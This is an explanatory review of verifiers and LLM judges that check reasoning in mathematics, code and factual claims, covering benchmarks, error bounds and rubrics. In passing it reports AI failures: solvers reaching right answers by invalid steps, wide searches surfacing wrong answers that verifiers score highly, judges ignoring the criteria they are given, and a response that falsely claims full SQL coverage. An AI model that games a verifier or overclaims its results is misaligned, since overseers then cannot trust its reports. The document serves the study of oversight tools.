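# Training a single verifier to audit reasoning across mathematics, code and natural-language claims

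## What a verifier does

A verifier is a model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution, or a single step of it, is correct. The solution usually comes from a language model, which writes out its reasoning step by step in what is called a reasoning trace. A trace can be convincing but wrong, and an error in one step can invalidate every step after it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, note that researchers have studied verifiers mainly in mathematics and nearby subjects, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one. Code and natural-language claims are separate domains with their own standards of correctness, and how well a single trained verifier can work across all of these domains is an open question.

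### One wrong step, four kinds of verdict

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and buys streaming instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The task is to work out how much he saves. In the proposed solution, the bundle costs 80% of 10 dollars, or 8, which brings the total with Netflix to 18 dollars and the saving to 42. This is wrong because Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, so the bundle costs 80% of 20 dollars, or 16. Tim therefore pays 26 dollars and saves 34.

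An outcome verifier (outcome reward model, or ORM) gives one verdict on the whole solution. Its training labels usually come from final answers. Because 42 is not 34, a solution like this one is labeled wrong, but the label doesn't show where the error is. A process verifier (process reward model, or PRM) scores each step. A good one would pass the opening line about the cable bill and give the line about the bundle a low score.

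Ranking whole solutions requires combining a process verifier's step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them to estimate the chance that every step is right. If the scores for Tim's four lines were 0.98, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, the product would be about 0.04. Lee and colleagues instead took the lowest step score, here 0.05. The later lines are awkward to score because 60 minus 18 is 42, but the subtraction uses a wrong number. Lightman and colleagues trained their verifier only on steps up to the first mistake.

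Outcome and process verifiers can each be discriminative or generative. A discriminative verifier outputs its score directly. A generative verifier first writes out its checking, and its score is the probability it then gives to "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. On Tim's problem, the discriminative outcome verifier in *Generative Verifiers* gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative one worked out that the bundle should cost 16 dollars and answered "No"; its score, averaged over many sampled checks, was 0.0015. This example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often the two forms' scores differ. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a generative process verifier to write a long check of a solution and end its discussion of each step with "correct" or "incorrect".

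| | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One number for the solution (measured: 0.999) | A written check, then "No" (measured: 0.0015) |
| Process | One number per step (invented: 0.98, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9) | A written check of each step: "correct" for the cable line, "incorrect" for the bundle |

### The recipe of 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced both GSM8K and the basic method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the generator and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one the verifier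 ranked highest became the answer.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. On small training sets, the verifier brought no benefit. Cobbe and colleagues also found two problems that persist in the field. Some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the training method labels them correct. Sampling more solutions also helped only up to about 400 per problem, after which accuracy fell. They suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

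Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier. This led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Heuristics that separate good school arithmetic from bad may be of little use for checking a computer program, so a verifier may not work well outside the domain it learned in.

### Choosing, rewarding, alerting

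Verifiers were first used to pick the best of several answers. They can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared this with rewarding correct final answers directly. They measured trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Trace error was 12.4% for the best model trained from final answers alone and 5.5% for a model rewarded by an outcome verifier. The size of the gain is uncertain, because human raters disagreed a good deal about individual steps and the two ranges overlap (2.1 to 22.8% and 2.6 to 8.4%). *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends this use beyond mathematics, with generative verifiers that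 are given a reference answer (a known correct answer) for comparison.

The remaining use of a verifier is to alert a human overseer to the traces that need checking, since the overseer cannot read them all. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents automatic error-finding as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for most people to check. A process verifier is attractive for this use because it points to a place in the text. A verifier can fail the overseer by passing errors or by raising false alarms, in which it marks correct steps or solutions as wrong. Declining to answer is similar to raising an alert, because a person can take the questions the system declines. When Uesato and colleagues allowed their system to abstain on 30% of questions, its final-answer error fell from about 13% to 2.7%.

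### Votes, scores and rankings

Suppose a model writes five solutions to Tim's problem and a verifier scores them as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| Solution | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | yes | 0.9 |
| B | 34 | yes | 0.4 |
| C | 42 | no | 0.6 |
| D | 42 | no | 0.3 |
| E | 42 | no | 0.2 |

Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Here N is 5 and the highest-scoring solution is A, which gives the answer 34. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer, here 42, without using the verifier, so it is the natural baseline for one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied majority voting to up to 40 samples per question and found that more samples gave consistently better results. Weighted voting adds up the verifier scores for each answer. The total is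 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 for 34 and 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 for 42, so weighted voting selects 34.

A vote weighted by the verifier's scores is often more accurate than either majority voting or the verifier alone, though not always by much. In one set-up on GSM8K, *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) reports 80.0% for majority voting, 65.9% for the verifier alone and 82.3% for the two combined. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) also found the weighted vote ahead on competition problems when 8 or more samples were drawn. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from combining the two, perhaps because their process verifier already beat the majority vote by a wide margin.

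AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a verifier scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The table's two correct and three incorrect solutions form six pairs. A outscores all three incorrect solutions and B outscores two, so the verifier ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 83%. An overseer must also set a threshold. At 0.5, the verifier passes C, which is incorrect, and raises a false alarm on B, which is correct.

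### Why a best-of-N gain is indirect evidence

If B's score is lowered from 0.4 to 0.1, best-of-5 still returns A, so its accuracy is still perfect. But B now ranks below every wrong solution, AUROC drops to 0.5 (three of six pairs ranked correctly), and the weighted vote goes to 42. Best-of-N accuracy depends only on which solution ranks first for each problem. It also depends on the generator, because every verifier gets the same result when all five solutions are wrong or all five are right.

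The larger difficulty is that best-of-N usually scores only final answers, while an auditor of reasoning must check the steps. ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for the competition set MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A strict verifier that rejects such solutions can score lower on best-of-N even though it judged the reasoning correctly.

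*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results on the two measures can differ. The team trained process verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and tested each with best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier cannot do well by passing or failing everything.

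| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Automatic, 860,000 samples | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Automatic, the older Math-Shepherd set | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The automatic labels came from letting a model continue a solution from each step and checking whether it reached the right answer. In best-of-8 selection, the three verifiers scored within two points of each other, and the one trained on the larger automatic set scored highest. All three scored below plain majority voting, which reached 66.2. At finding errors, the verifier trained on human labels led by more than 16 points. The gap was largest on solutions that had right answers but wrong steps, where the human-labelled verifier located the error in 38.2% of cases on average and the Math-Shepherd one in 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that several published process verifiers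 gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had shifted towards grading answers instead of steps.

A best-of-N gain shows that a verifier is useful for selection. For an overseer, testing the verifier on reasoning whose errors have been marked gives stronger evidence. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both tests. For verifiers that output plain scores, the test on marked errors requires choosing a cut-off between correct and incorrect steps, while best-of-N does not require one.

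### Three meanings of "one verifier"

A "single verifier" can mean one set of weights trained on every domain of interest. Lee and colleagues built verifiers like this, training and testing them on questions from 14 subjects.

A single verifier can also mean one trained in one domain and used in another. Khalifa and colleagues trained theirs only on mathematics, then tested it on physics questions and programming tasks. In the earlier *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a process verifier trained on mathematics selected answers to recent school science exams. It scored 80.0% in chemistry, against 71.7% for majority voting, and 86.7% in physics, against 82.2%. There were 60 chemistry questions and 45 physics questions, so it led by about five questions in chemistry and two in physics.

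The phrase can also mean a general language model with no special training as a verifier, prompted to check reasoning in any domain, perhaps with different instructions for each. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests 21 such models on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Tailored instructions do not always help. On a sample of only 60 MATH problems, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a small model's verdicts were accurate 85.0% of the time with a prompt written for that dataset, and between 80.6% and 88.9% of the time with three generic prompts.

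A capable model also does not check equally well in every subject. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. In mathematics, 76.7% of the answers that ended up as high-confidence were right, compared with 27.6% of the others. In biology and medicine, the figures were 50.0% and 32.9%. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, but this may be due to chance because there were only 25 questions.

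The alternative to these is a separate checker for each kind of task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one group of datasets, a program that compares mathematical expressions for another, a language model as judge for a third, and test cases for code. This works in a laboratory because every question comes with a reference answer or a set of tests, but an overseer of a deployed system often has neither.

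One reason to want a single verifier is that step labels are scarce in some domains. Mathematics has many, including the 800,000 human judgements that Lightman and colleagues released, but labelling is hard even there. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training, and about 30% of solutions were still discarded, mostly because the experts could not agree. Lee and colleagues point out that step labels in specialised subjects are costly, which is why multi-domain work has turned to labels from language models. If training on one domain improves verification in another, which is called transfer, well-labelled domains could make up for poorly labelled ones.

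The other reason is that real tasks mix domains. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a new road layout has reduced accidents. The system may look up the figures, write a script to process them, work out a percentage and draw a conclusion in prose. If each verifier is trained for only one domain, somebody has to split this reasoning trace and send each piece to the right verifier. Every verifier may then miss an error in how the pieces fit together, such as a script that correctly averages the wrong column. A shared verifier could read the whole trace, but it would have to change its criterion for what counts as correct as it moved from the figures to the script to the conclusion.

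## Deciding what counts as an error in each domain

In the road-layout task, the accident figures must match their source, the script must do what the user asked, and the evidence must support the conclusion. Anyone training a shared verifier has to decide on these standards before labelling data, because the verifier will learn whatever standards the labels reflect.

### Proof steps, programs and factual claims

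A mathematical step is correct if it follows from the conditions of the problem and the steps before it. A step that reaches a true result by an invalid method is still an error. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is right, but doing the same to 26/63 leaves 2/3, which is wrong. A verifier needs the problem and all the earlier steps to judge a step, since a condition such as "n is odd" may appear only in the first line.

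A proof that depends on a false step is invalid, whatever steps follow. But a language model can notice a mistake, withdraw the step and start again, so that its final argument no longer depends on it. The labelling rule has to state whether the withdrawn step still counts as an error. Rounding is an error in a proof unless the proof also bounds the rounding error, so writing 1.41 for √2 is wrong in a proof but usually fine in an engineering exercise. Proofs can omit steps that the intended reader can fill in, though a verifier trained on formal proofs may learn to reject those gaps too.

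A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every permitted input, and tests cover only some of those inputs. Suppose the specification requires the median of a list of numbers. The program sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the upper of the two middle elements if the length is even. It passes every test that uses a list of odd length, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of the correct median, 2.5. A test can also reject a correct program, for instance by requiring the text "2.50" when the specification requires only a number.

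A verifier of code needs the specification, the whole program and details such as the language version. Test results give it further evidence. Later lines can repair earlier mistakes. For example, if a program mistakenly sets a running total to 1 but resets it to 0 before adding anything, its sums are still right. One wrong character can break a program, and many very different programs can meet the same specification.

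A factual claim needs supporting evidence. A council table showing 42 accidents in the year before a new layout opened and 28 in the year after supports the claim that accidents fell by a third. A table showing 42 and 45 refutes it. A table that stops on opening day does neither, and the claim may still be true. A verifier that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" needs a rule for this third case. An overseer who wants to catch unsupported claims would flag it, while someone looking only for falsehoods would let it pass.

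To check a natural-language claim, the verifier needs the claim, the evidence (which may have to be found first) and enough of the surrounding text to tell, for example, which road and which years the claim is about. A later sentence can correct or narrow an earlier one. One false claim also doesn't necessarily make the others false, since the accident counts for a road may be right even if its opening date is wrong. "About a third" is a fair description of 31% in a newspaper, but not in a table of official statistics.

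| | Mathematical step | Program | Factual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows from what precedes it | Meets the specification on every permitted input | Evidence supports it |
| What the verifier must see | Problem and all earlier steps | Specification, whole program, language version | Claim, its context, evidence |
| Later repair | Only if the solver withdraws the step and redoes the argument | Yes, if the final program behaves correctly | Yes, by a correction or qualification |
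| Imprecision | No unbounded rounding; gaps a reader can fill | Whatever the specification allows | Depends on the purpose |

Benchmarks often grade longer natural-language answers on several criteria. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge reads the task, a reference solution and the answer, then marks the answer on ten dimensions. These include reaching the right result, finding the legal issues, citing the right provisions and applying the rules to the facts. The marks add up to a score out of 100, which the benchmark converts to the 18-point German grading scale. A well-argued answer with the wrong result can therefore still earn points, much as it would in a law exam.

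*BLUEX v2* (2026), built from Brazilian university entrance exams, splits each official answer into yes/no criteria of equal weight. One question asks what ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP supplies the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The three criteria are that the answer says ATP supplies energy, mentions the detachment and names both proteins. An answer stating that ATP supplies the energy to bind actin to myosin would meet the first and third criteria and score two thirds, although it gets the mechanism backwards. Partial credit suits an exam, but an overseer checking whether a statement is true would need a different rule.

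### The lowest error a verifier can reach

The step "x² = 4, so x = 2" is acceptable when x is the length of a side, because a length cannot be negative. In a proof about real numbers it is wrong, because x could also be −2. Suppose a verifier is given this step without its context 100 times. In 70 cases x is a length and the right verdict is "accept", while in the other 30 it is "reject".

The verifier sees the same input in all 100 cases, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. It makes 70 errors if it always rejects and 30 if it always accepts, and no policy does better than 30. Accepting at random 70% of the time makes 42 errors on average, because it wrongly accepts 21 of the bad cases and wrongly rejects 21 of the good ones. Giving a score instead of a verdict doesn't solve the problem. A score of 0.7 would be calibrated, but every case would get it, so AUROC among them would be 50%.

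In general, let v be everything the verifier sees, P(v) how often that input occurs, and p(v) the share of its occurrences for which "accept" is the right verdict. The best single verdict on v errs on the smaller of the two shares, so over all inputs:

lowest possible error = Σ P(v) × min(p(v), 1 − p(v))

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. If lines like the one about x make up 10% of the data and every other input has only one right verdict, the lowest possible error is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. This barely lowers overall accuracy, but all of the errors fall on steps where the setting matters. The lowest possible error also depends on the mix of cases. A verifier that learned to accept the line from this 70/30 mixture would be wrong about it every time if its users worked only on proofs over the reals.

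The verifier can also err through lack of skill. If it errs on 38 of the 100 cases, 30 of those errors are unavoidable given its input, and the other 8 are mistakes such as misreading the equation. More data or a larger model may remove the 8, but not the 30. Even a million more examples with the same 70/30 split would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

Adding information to the input can remove the 30 errors. If the input includes the setting, the verifier can accept every length case and reject every proof case, so the lowest possible error is zero. Imperfect information also helps. Suppose a label names the setting correctly for 90% of each kind of case. It marks 66 cases as lengths, of which 3 are really proofs, and 34 as proofs, of which 7 are really lengths. Following the label gives 10 errors instead of 30.

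Mathematics and code can have different standards without conflict, because a verifier can usually tell a Python function from an algebraic step and apply a different rule to each. Standards conflict when they require different verdicts on the same visible text, which can happen even within one domain. For example, two sets of school algebra solutions may look alike even though only one set's annotators counted a skipped case as an error. A practical check is to train the verifier with and without a tag that names the source of each label. If more data has stopped helping but the tag reduces error, the labels probably follow conflicting standards.

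It is harder to say how often standards clash in practice. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *Where and What to Reward?*, where they used reinforcement learning to train the same 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards. One reward came from a program that compared only the final answer with a reference. Another came from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response without access to the reference. Applied to the same mathematics questions, the two rewards led to similar accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems (79.8% and 78.8%), but the reward model led to somewhat lower accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks (57.6% against 61.1%).

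The gap was wider in conversation. On questions from many subjects, Yin and colleagues used the same reward model in place of a small model that compared final answers. Every mathematics score changed by at most 1.5 points, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies, rose from 35.1% to 47.8%. The two standards seem to agree on much of mathematics and differ where an answer's quality depends on more than its final line. However, these figures measure the models trained with each reward, not how often the rewards gave the right verdict.

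### Giving the verifier its criterion

If the setting is missing, it can be supplied along with the step. "Each inference must hold for every real number that the conditions allow" and "x is a length in metres" lead to opposite verdicts on x = 2. Researchers call a general instruction of this kind a principle and a list of specific requirements a rubric. Given either as input, the same verifier can apply different standards without retraining.

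In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generalist reward model that writes its own principles for what a good response to each query should do. It then critiques and scores each response against those principles. The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, uses reinforcement learning to improve both the principles and the critiques. After training, the model can write several sets of principles and critiques for the same responses and combine the scores by voting, and a second model can filter out poor samples. DeepSeek reported better results than earlier reward models on several benchmarks, and further gains from extra sampling, though some tasks remained difficult.

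A model that writes its principles from the query alone adds no information about the setting. If the query does not specify whether x is a length, the model can only guess. In terms of the formula, this method can bring a verifier closer to its lowest possible error by making it apply knowledge it already has, but cannot lower that limit. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that people can reasonably rank the same responses differently, so a principle that the model picks automatically may not be the one the user wants.

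Yu and colleagues' verifier takes the principle from the user. They wrote 200 principles by hand, 150 for training and 50 for testing, in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. Each training example combines a principle, a prompt and a list of responses with scores and a ranking. To produce the labels, language models rated the responses against the principle, and a program kept the orderings that most of the models agreed on. The training set had about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs of responses.

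The verifier started as Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. In training, it wrote several evaluations of each list of responses, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones closer to the consensus. The reward weighted accuracy at 85% and format at 15%. The penalty for ranking two responses in the wrong order was larger when they differed more in quality. For example, if the true scores were 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses carried a larger penalty than swapping the last two.

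The team tested it on RABench, their benchmark for the 50 unseen principles. The figures are the percentage of response pairs ranked correctly.

| Version | Mathematics prompts | Coding prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 66.6 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Principles removed in training and use | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.4 |
| Imitation of labelled evaluations instead of reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 64.6 | 62.3 |
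| No written reasoning when in use | 65.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

The version without principles is the closest measured case to the line about x. The right ranking depends on a principle the verifier isn't given, and accuracy is 14.5 points lower overall and 24.4 points lower on coding prompts. Removing the principles also made the training labels harder to learn from, so the drop reflects both missing information and a less skilled verifier.

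RABench provides limited evidence of how well a verifier checks reasoning. Its mathematics column covers responses to mathematical prompts, but the verifier may have had to rank them by tone or layout. Even the logic category includes principles such as a preference for coherent thought, which doesn't specify when a proof step is valid. The initial test labels also came from a consensus of four language models, including GPT-4.1, which scored 82.5% on the benchmark. Human annotators then checked each ranking and agreed with each other 89% of the time. Part of RewardAnything's gain may still come from learning to rate responses as such models do.

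A second test, RM-Bench, comes closer to measuring correctness. It includes mathematics and code, and its hard setting pairs a correct, concise response with a wrong one that is more detailed and better formatted. Yu and colleagues supplied a principle that ranked factual accuracy above presentation and length. RewardAnything scored 90.3% on mathematics and 75.2% on code, compared with 77.1% and 57.0% for Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues also varied the wording of the principles and got better results from those with clear priorities and structured rules.

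*Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that even when a judge follows a given principle, its evaluation policy usually stays inside the model, where nobody can read or edit it. The paper's design turns a written general rubric into specific criteria for the two responses, compares them on each criterion and combines the results outside the model. An overseer can then see which criterion decided the overall verdict, though the verdict on each criterion may still be wrong.

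### Whether verdicts follow the criterion

A supplied criterion is useful only if the verdict depends on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this by keeping an answer fixed and reversing the criterion. It uses 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics, with answers from the models Gemma and LLaMA. A judge that followed the criterion would reverse its verdict every time, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with LLaMA's. Random guessing would have produced reversals in about half of the pairs, so the judge was mostly repeating its first verdict. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but some imperfect reversals may remain, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

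A judge's prior knowledge can also override the standard it is given. When a judge compares an answer with a reference, replacing the reference should change what counts as correct, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow swapped references. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed, so the judges could make the comparison and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their beliefs. This matters when the reference is newer than the judge's training data, because a judge that relies on memory would mark a correct, up-to-date answer as wrong.

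Even a judge that reads a criterion correctly may not treat it as binding. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had experts write a yes/no rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. With these rubrics, the best judge picked the preferred response 85.3% of the time. Some of the remaining errors reflect real ambiguity, but in other cases the judge noted a failure and then ignored it. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that response B did not provide one, but chose B anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both responses failed a required item, and the judge picked a winner by counting the items each had met.

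That kind of trade-off is dangerous when a verifier audits reasoning, since clear writing cannot make up for an invalid step. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates hard rules from graded principles. Its method ranks responses by the hard rules first and uses the average score on the principles only to break ties. Ties occurred in 41–42% of pairs, and the average score correctly identified the better response in 58–59% of those ties, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

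Changing the wording of a judge's instructions can show which verdicts are sensitive to the criterion. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives five judge models the same items under three wordings. Under the standard wording, the judge picks the better or correct response. Under the strict wording, it rejects a response for any material error. Under the third, it checks factual support and compliance with instructions before choosing. Each wording is tested with the responses in both orders. An overseer could use the same method to find the items on which the standard and strict wordings lead to different verdicts, and decide those by hand.

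### Who writes the criterion, and what a wrong one does

People cannot write a rubric for every query, so many systems have a model write them. RubricBench measures how much accuracy this loses by testing each judge with no rubric, a rubric it wrote itself, and a human-written one. The table shows how often four of the judges chose the preferred response, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
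|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Some scores are below 50% because the benchmark favours pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. All seven judges in the comparison were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. The gap extends beyond matters of taste, since human rubrics raised DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy from 55.6% to 89.2% on science and mathematics and from 58.7% to 92.6% on coding. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so later ones may write better rubrics.

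The benchmark includes cases in which a wrong criterion reverses the verdict. In one, a user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The first response asks for the interest rate, while the second assumes 3% and computes a figure. The human rubric favours the first because it requires the response to notice that the rate is missing, whereas the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so favours the second. The calculation may well be valid as mathematics, but nothing in the question supports the 3%, so a verifier that applied only the mathematical standard would miss the error.

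In another case, the user asks for code that converts every possible SQL query into MongoDB's format. The human rubric requires the response to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires full coverage and a particular software library that the user never mentioned. Under the model's rubric, the response that admits the limits fails, and one that falsely claims to handle everything passes.

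Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics from five automatic methods with the human-written ones. The automatic rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of their own items matched no human item. The unmatched items may still be good, but the human items they missed are a clear loss. Sampling more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, whereas going from 2 human-written items to 8 raised its score from 64.5% to 72.7%.

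The minimum-error argument predicts this pattern when information is missing, but lack of skill could also produce it. A request for a walking tour for elderly visitors implies rest breaks, and a better model could infer that from the request alone. But if a request fits several standards, even a better model could not work out which one the annotator had in mind.

Using one model in several roles brings a further risk. In *BLUEX v2*, Sabiá-4 writes the criteria, judges by them and is also one of the 21 models under evaluation, which the paper lists as a threat to validity. Sabiá-4 derives the criteria from the official exam answers, which limits this risk. *BenGER* compares its model judge with several human graders on a subset of the answers and repeats the marking with five other judges. Without such checks, a misreading in the criteria can carry through to the verdicts, and readers cannot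 detect it from the scores alone.

Some newer methods also train the model that writes the rubrics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, which alternate between training that model and training the judge that applies the rubrics. Better training can produce rubrics that fit the training labels more closely, but it doesn't settle whose standard those labels express. *JudgeProfile* (2026) makes this point about judges in general and recommends specifying which qualities take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. For the line about x, someone has to state whether negative values are allowed.

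## Checking answers against a known answer

A reference answer settles much of the dispute about x. If the answer key has "2 or −2", a solution that gives only 2 is wrong, and nobody has to tell the verifier whether x is a length. The verifier only has to check that the response matches the key and is in the form the question asked for. This task is much the same for a fraction, a chemical formula or a date, so it is where a single verifier is most likely to cover many subjects. But it is possible only where someone already knows the answer, as in benchmarks and in reinforcement learning on solved problems.

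### Where fixed rules fail

The simplest checker is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference character by character. Math-Verify, an open-source tool from Hugging Face, instead tests whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent. But *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three correct answers that a checker based on Math-Verify rejected.

| Reference answer | Response |
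|---|---|
| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |
| 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |

A joule is a newton-metre, so the first two answers are identical. The second response differs from its reference in wording and rounding, and the third leaves out the names of the coordinates. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a physics case that needs some algebra. The reference for a particle's path is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response is x = (3/2)y + 10, which is the same line solved for x. A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but every new subject brings more cases.

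An equivalence test can also accept wrong answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that a problem asking for a simplified expression should not accept an unsimplified one. If the task is to simplify 6/8, the answer "6/8" is wrong even though it equals the reference answer, 3/4. They also note that some references list several valid answers and any one is enough, but a question about the roots of an equation may require all of them. A checker therefore needs the question as well as the two answers.

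*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several rule-based tools on responses from 15 language models. Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 86.7% of mathematics answers but only 53.8% of multiple-choice answers. The checker in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, was right on 84.7% and 72.5% of them, respectively, but it could not handle short text answers or classification labels.

Ma and colleagues report a much larger failure rate. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while their own trained model, General-Verifier, accepted 78.7%. Because Gemini had judged every answer in the sample correct, this comparison measures only false rejections, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. General-Verifier was also trained on Gemini's verdicts, so its score partly measures how well it learned to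 reproduce them.

### Building a trained answer checker

Large general models can do this comparison, but they are expensive to run on every response. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge their test set of about 6,000 items, and $20.15 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reinforcement learning can need millions of verdicts, so three teams trained smaller models for the job in 2025.

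| | General-Verifier | xVerify | CompassVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion | 3 to 32 billion |
| Source of labels | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o and human annotators | Agreement among models, with human checks |
| Part of the response it reads | Extracted final answer | Whole response | Whole response |
| Output | Written check, then true or false | Verdict only | Verdict only |

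Ma and colleagues began with about 5 million web instructions and returned to the original pages to find questions with human-written answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out roughly a million questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each question eight times, and the team dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. About 230,000 remained, in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities. The team then trained General-Verifier, starting from a small model specialised in mathematics, on Gemini's attempts and its verdicts on them.

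The team then used it as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter solver. After 120 steps, the solver scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in 14 subject areas, against 58.1% for one trained with the rule-based checker. It led by 0.4 to 1.5 points on three other measures. The gains are modest given how many right answers the rules rejected. One possible reason is that the rules rarely reward a wrong answer, so a solver trained with them gets fewer rewards, but most are for right answers.

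For xVerify, Chen and colleagues drew training and test items from 191,600 responses they had collected from 19 models on 24 datasets. The items fall into four types: multiple choice, mathematics, short text answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled every item twice under different prompts. Human annotators then labelled all the test items, but only those training items that were harder mathematics problems or had received conflicting labels from GPT-4o. To train the verifier on varied answer formats, the team rewrote option letters as Roman numerals, generated three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical answer, and made over 1,000 changes to the sentence stating the final answer. The final training set had 43,204 items.

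The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, judged 96.9% of the test items correctly, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. A harder test set used seven datasets absent from training and included responses by four new models. On that set, the small verifier scored 95.5% and GPT-4o scored 96.2%.

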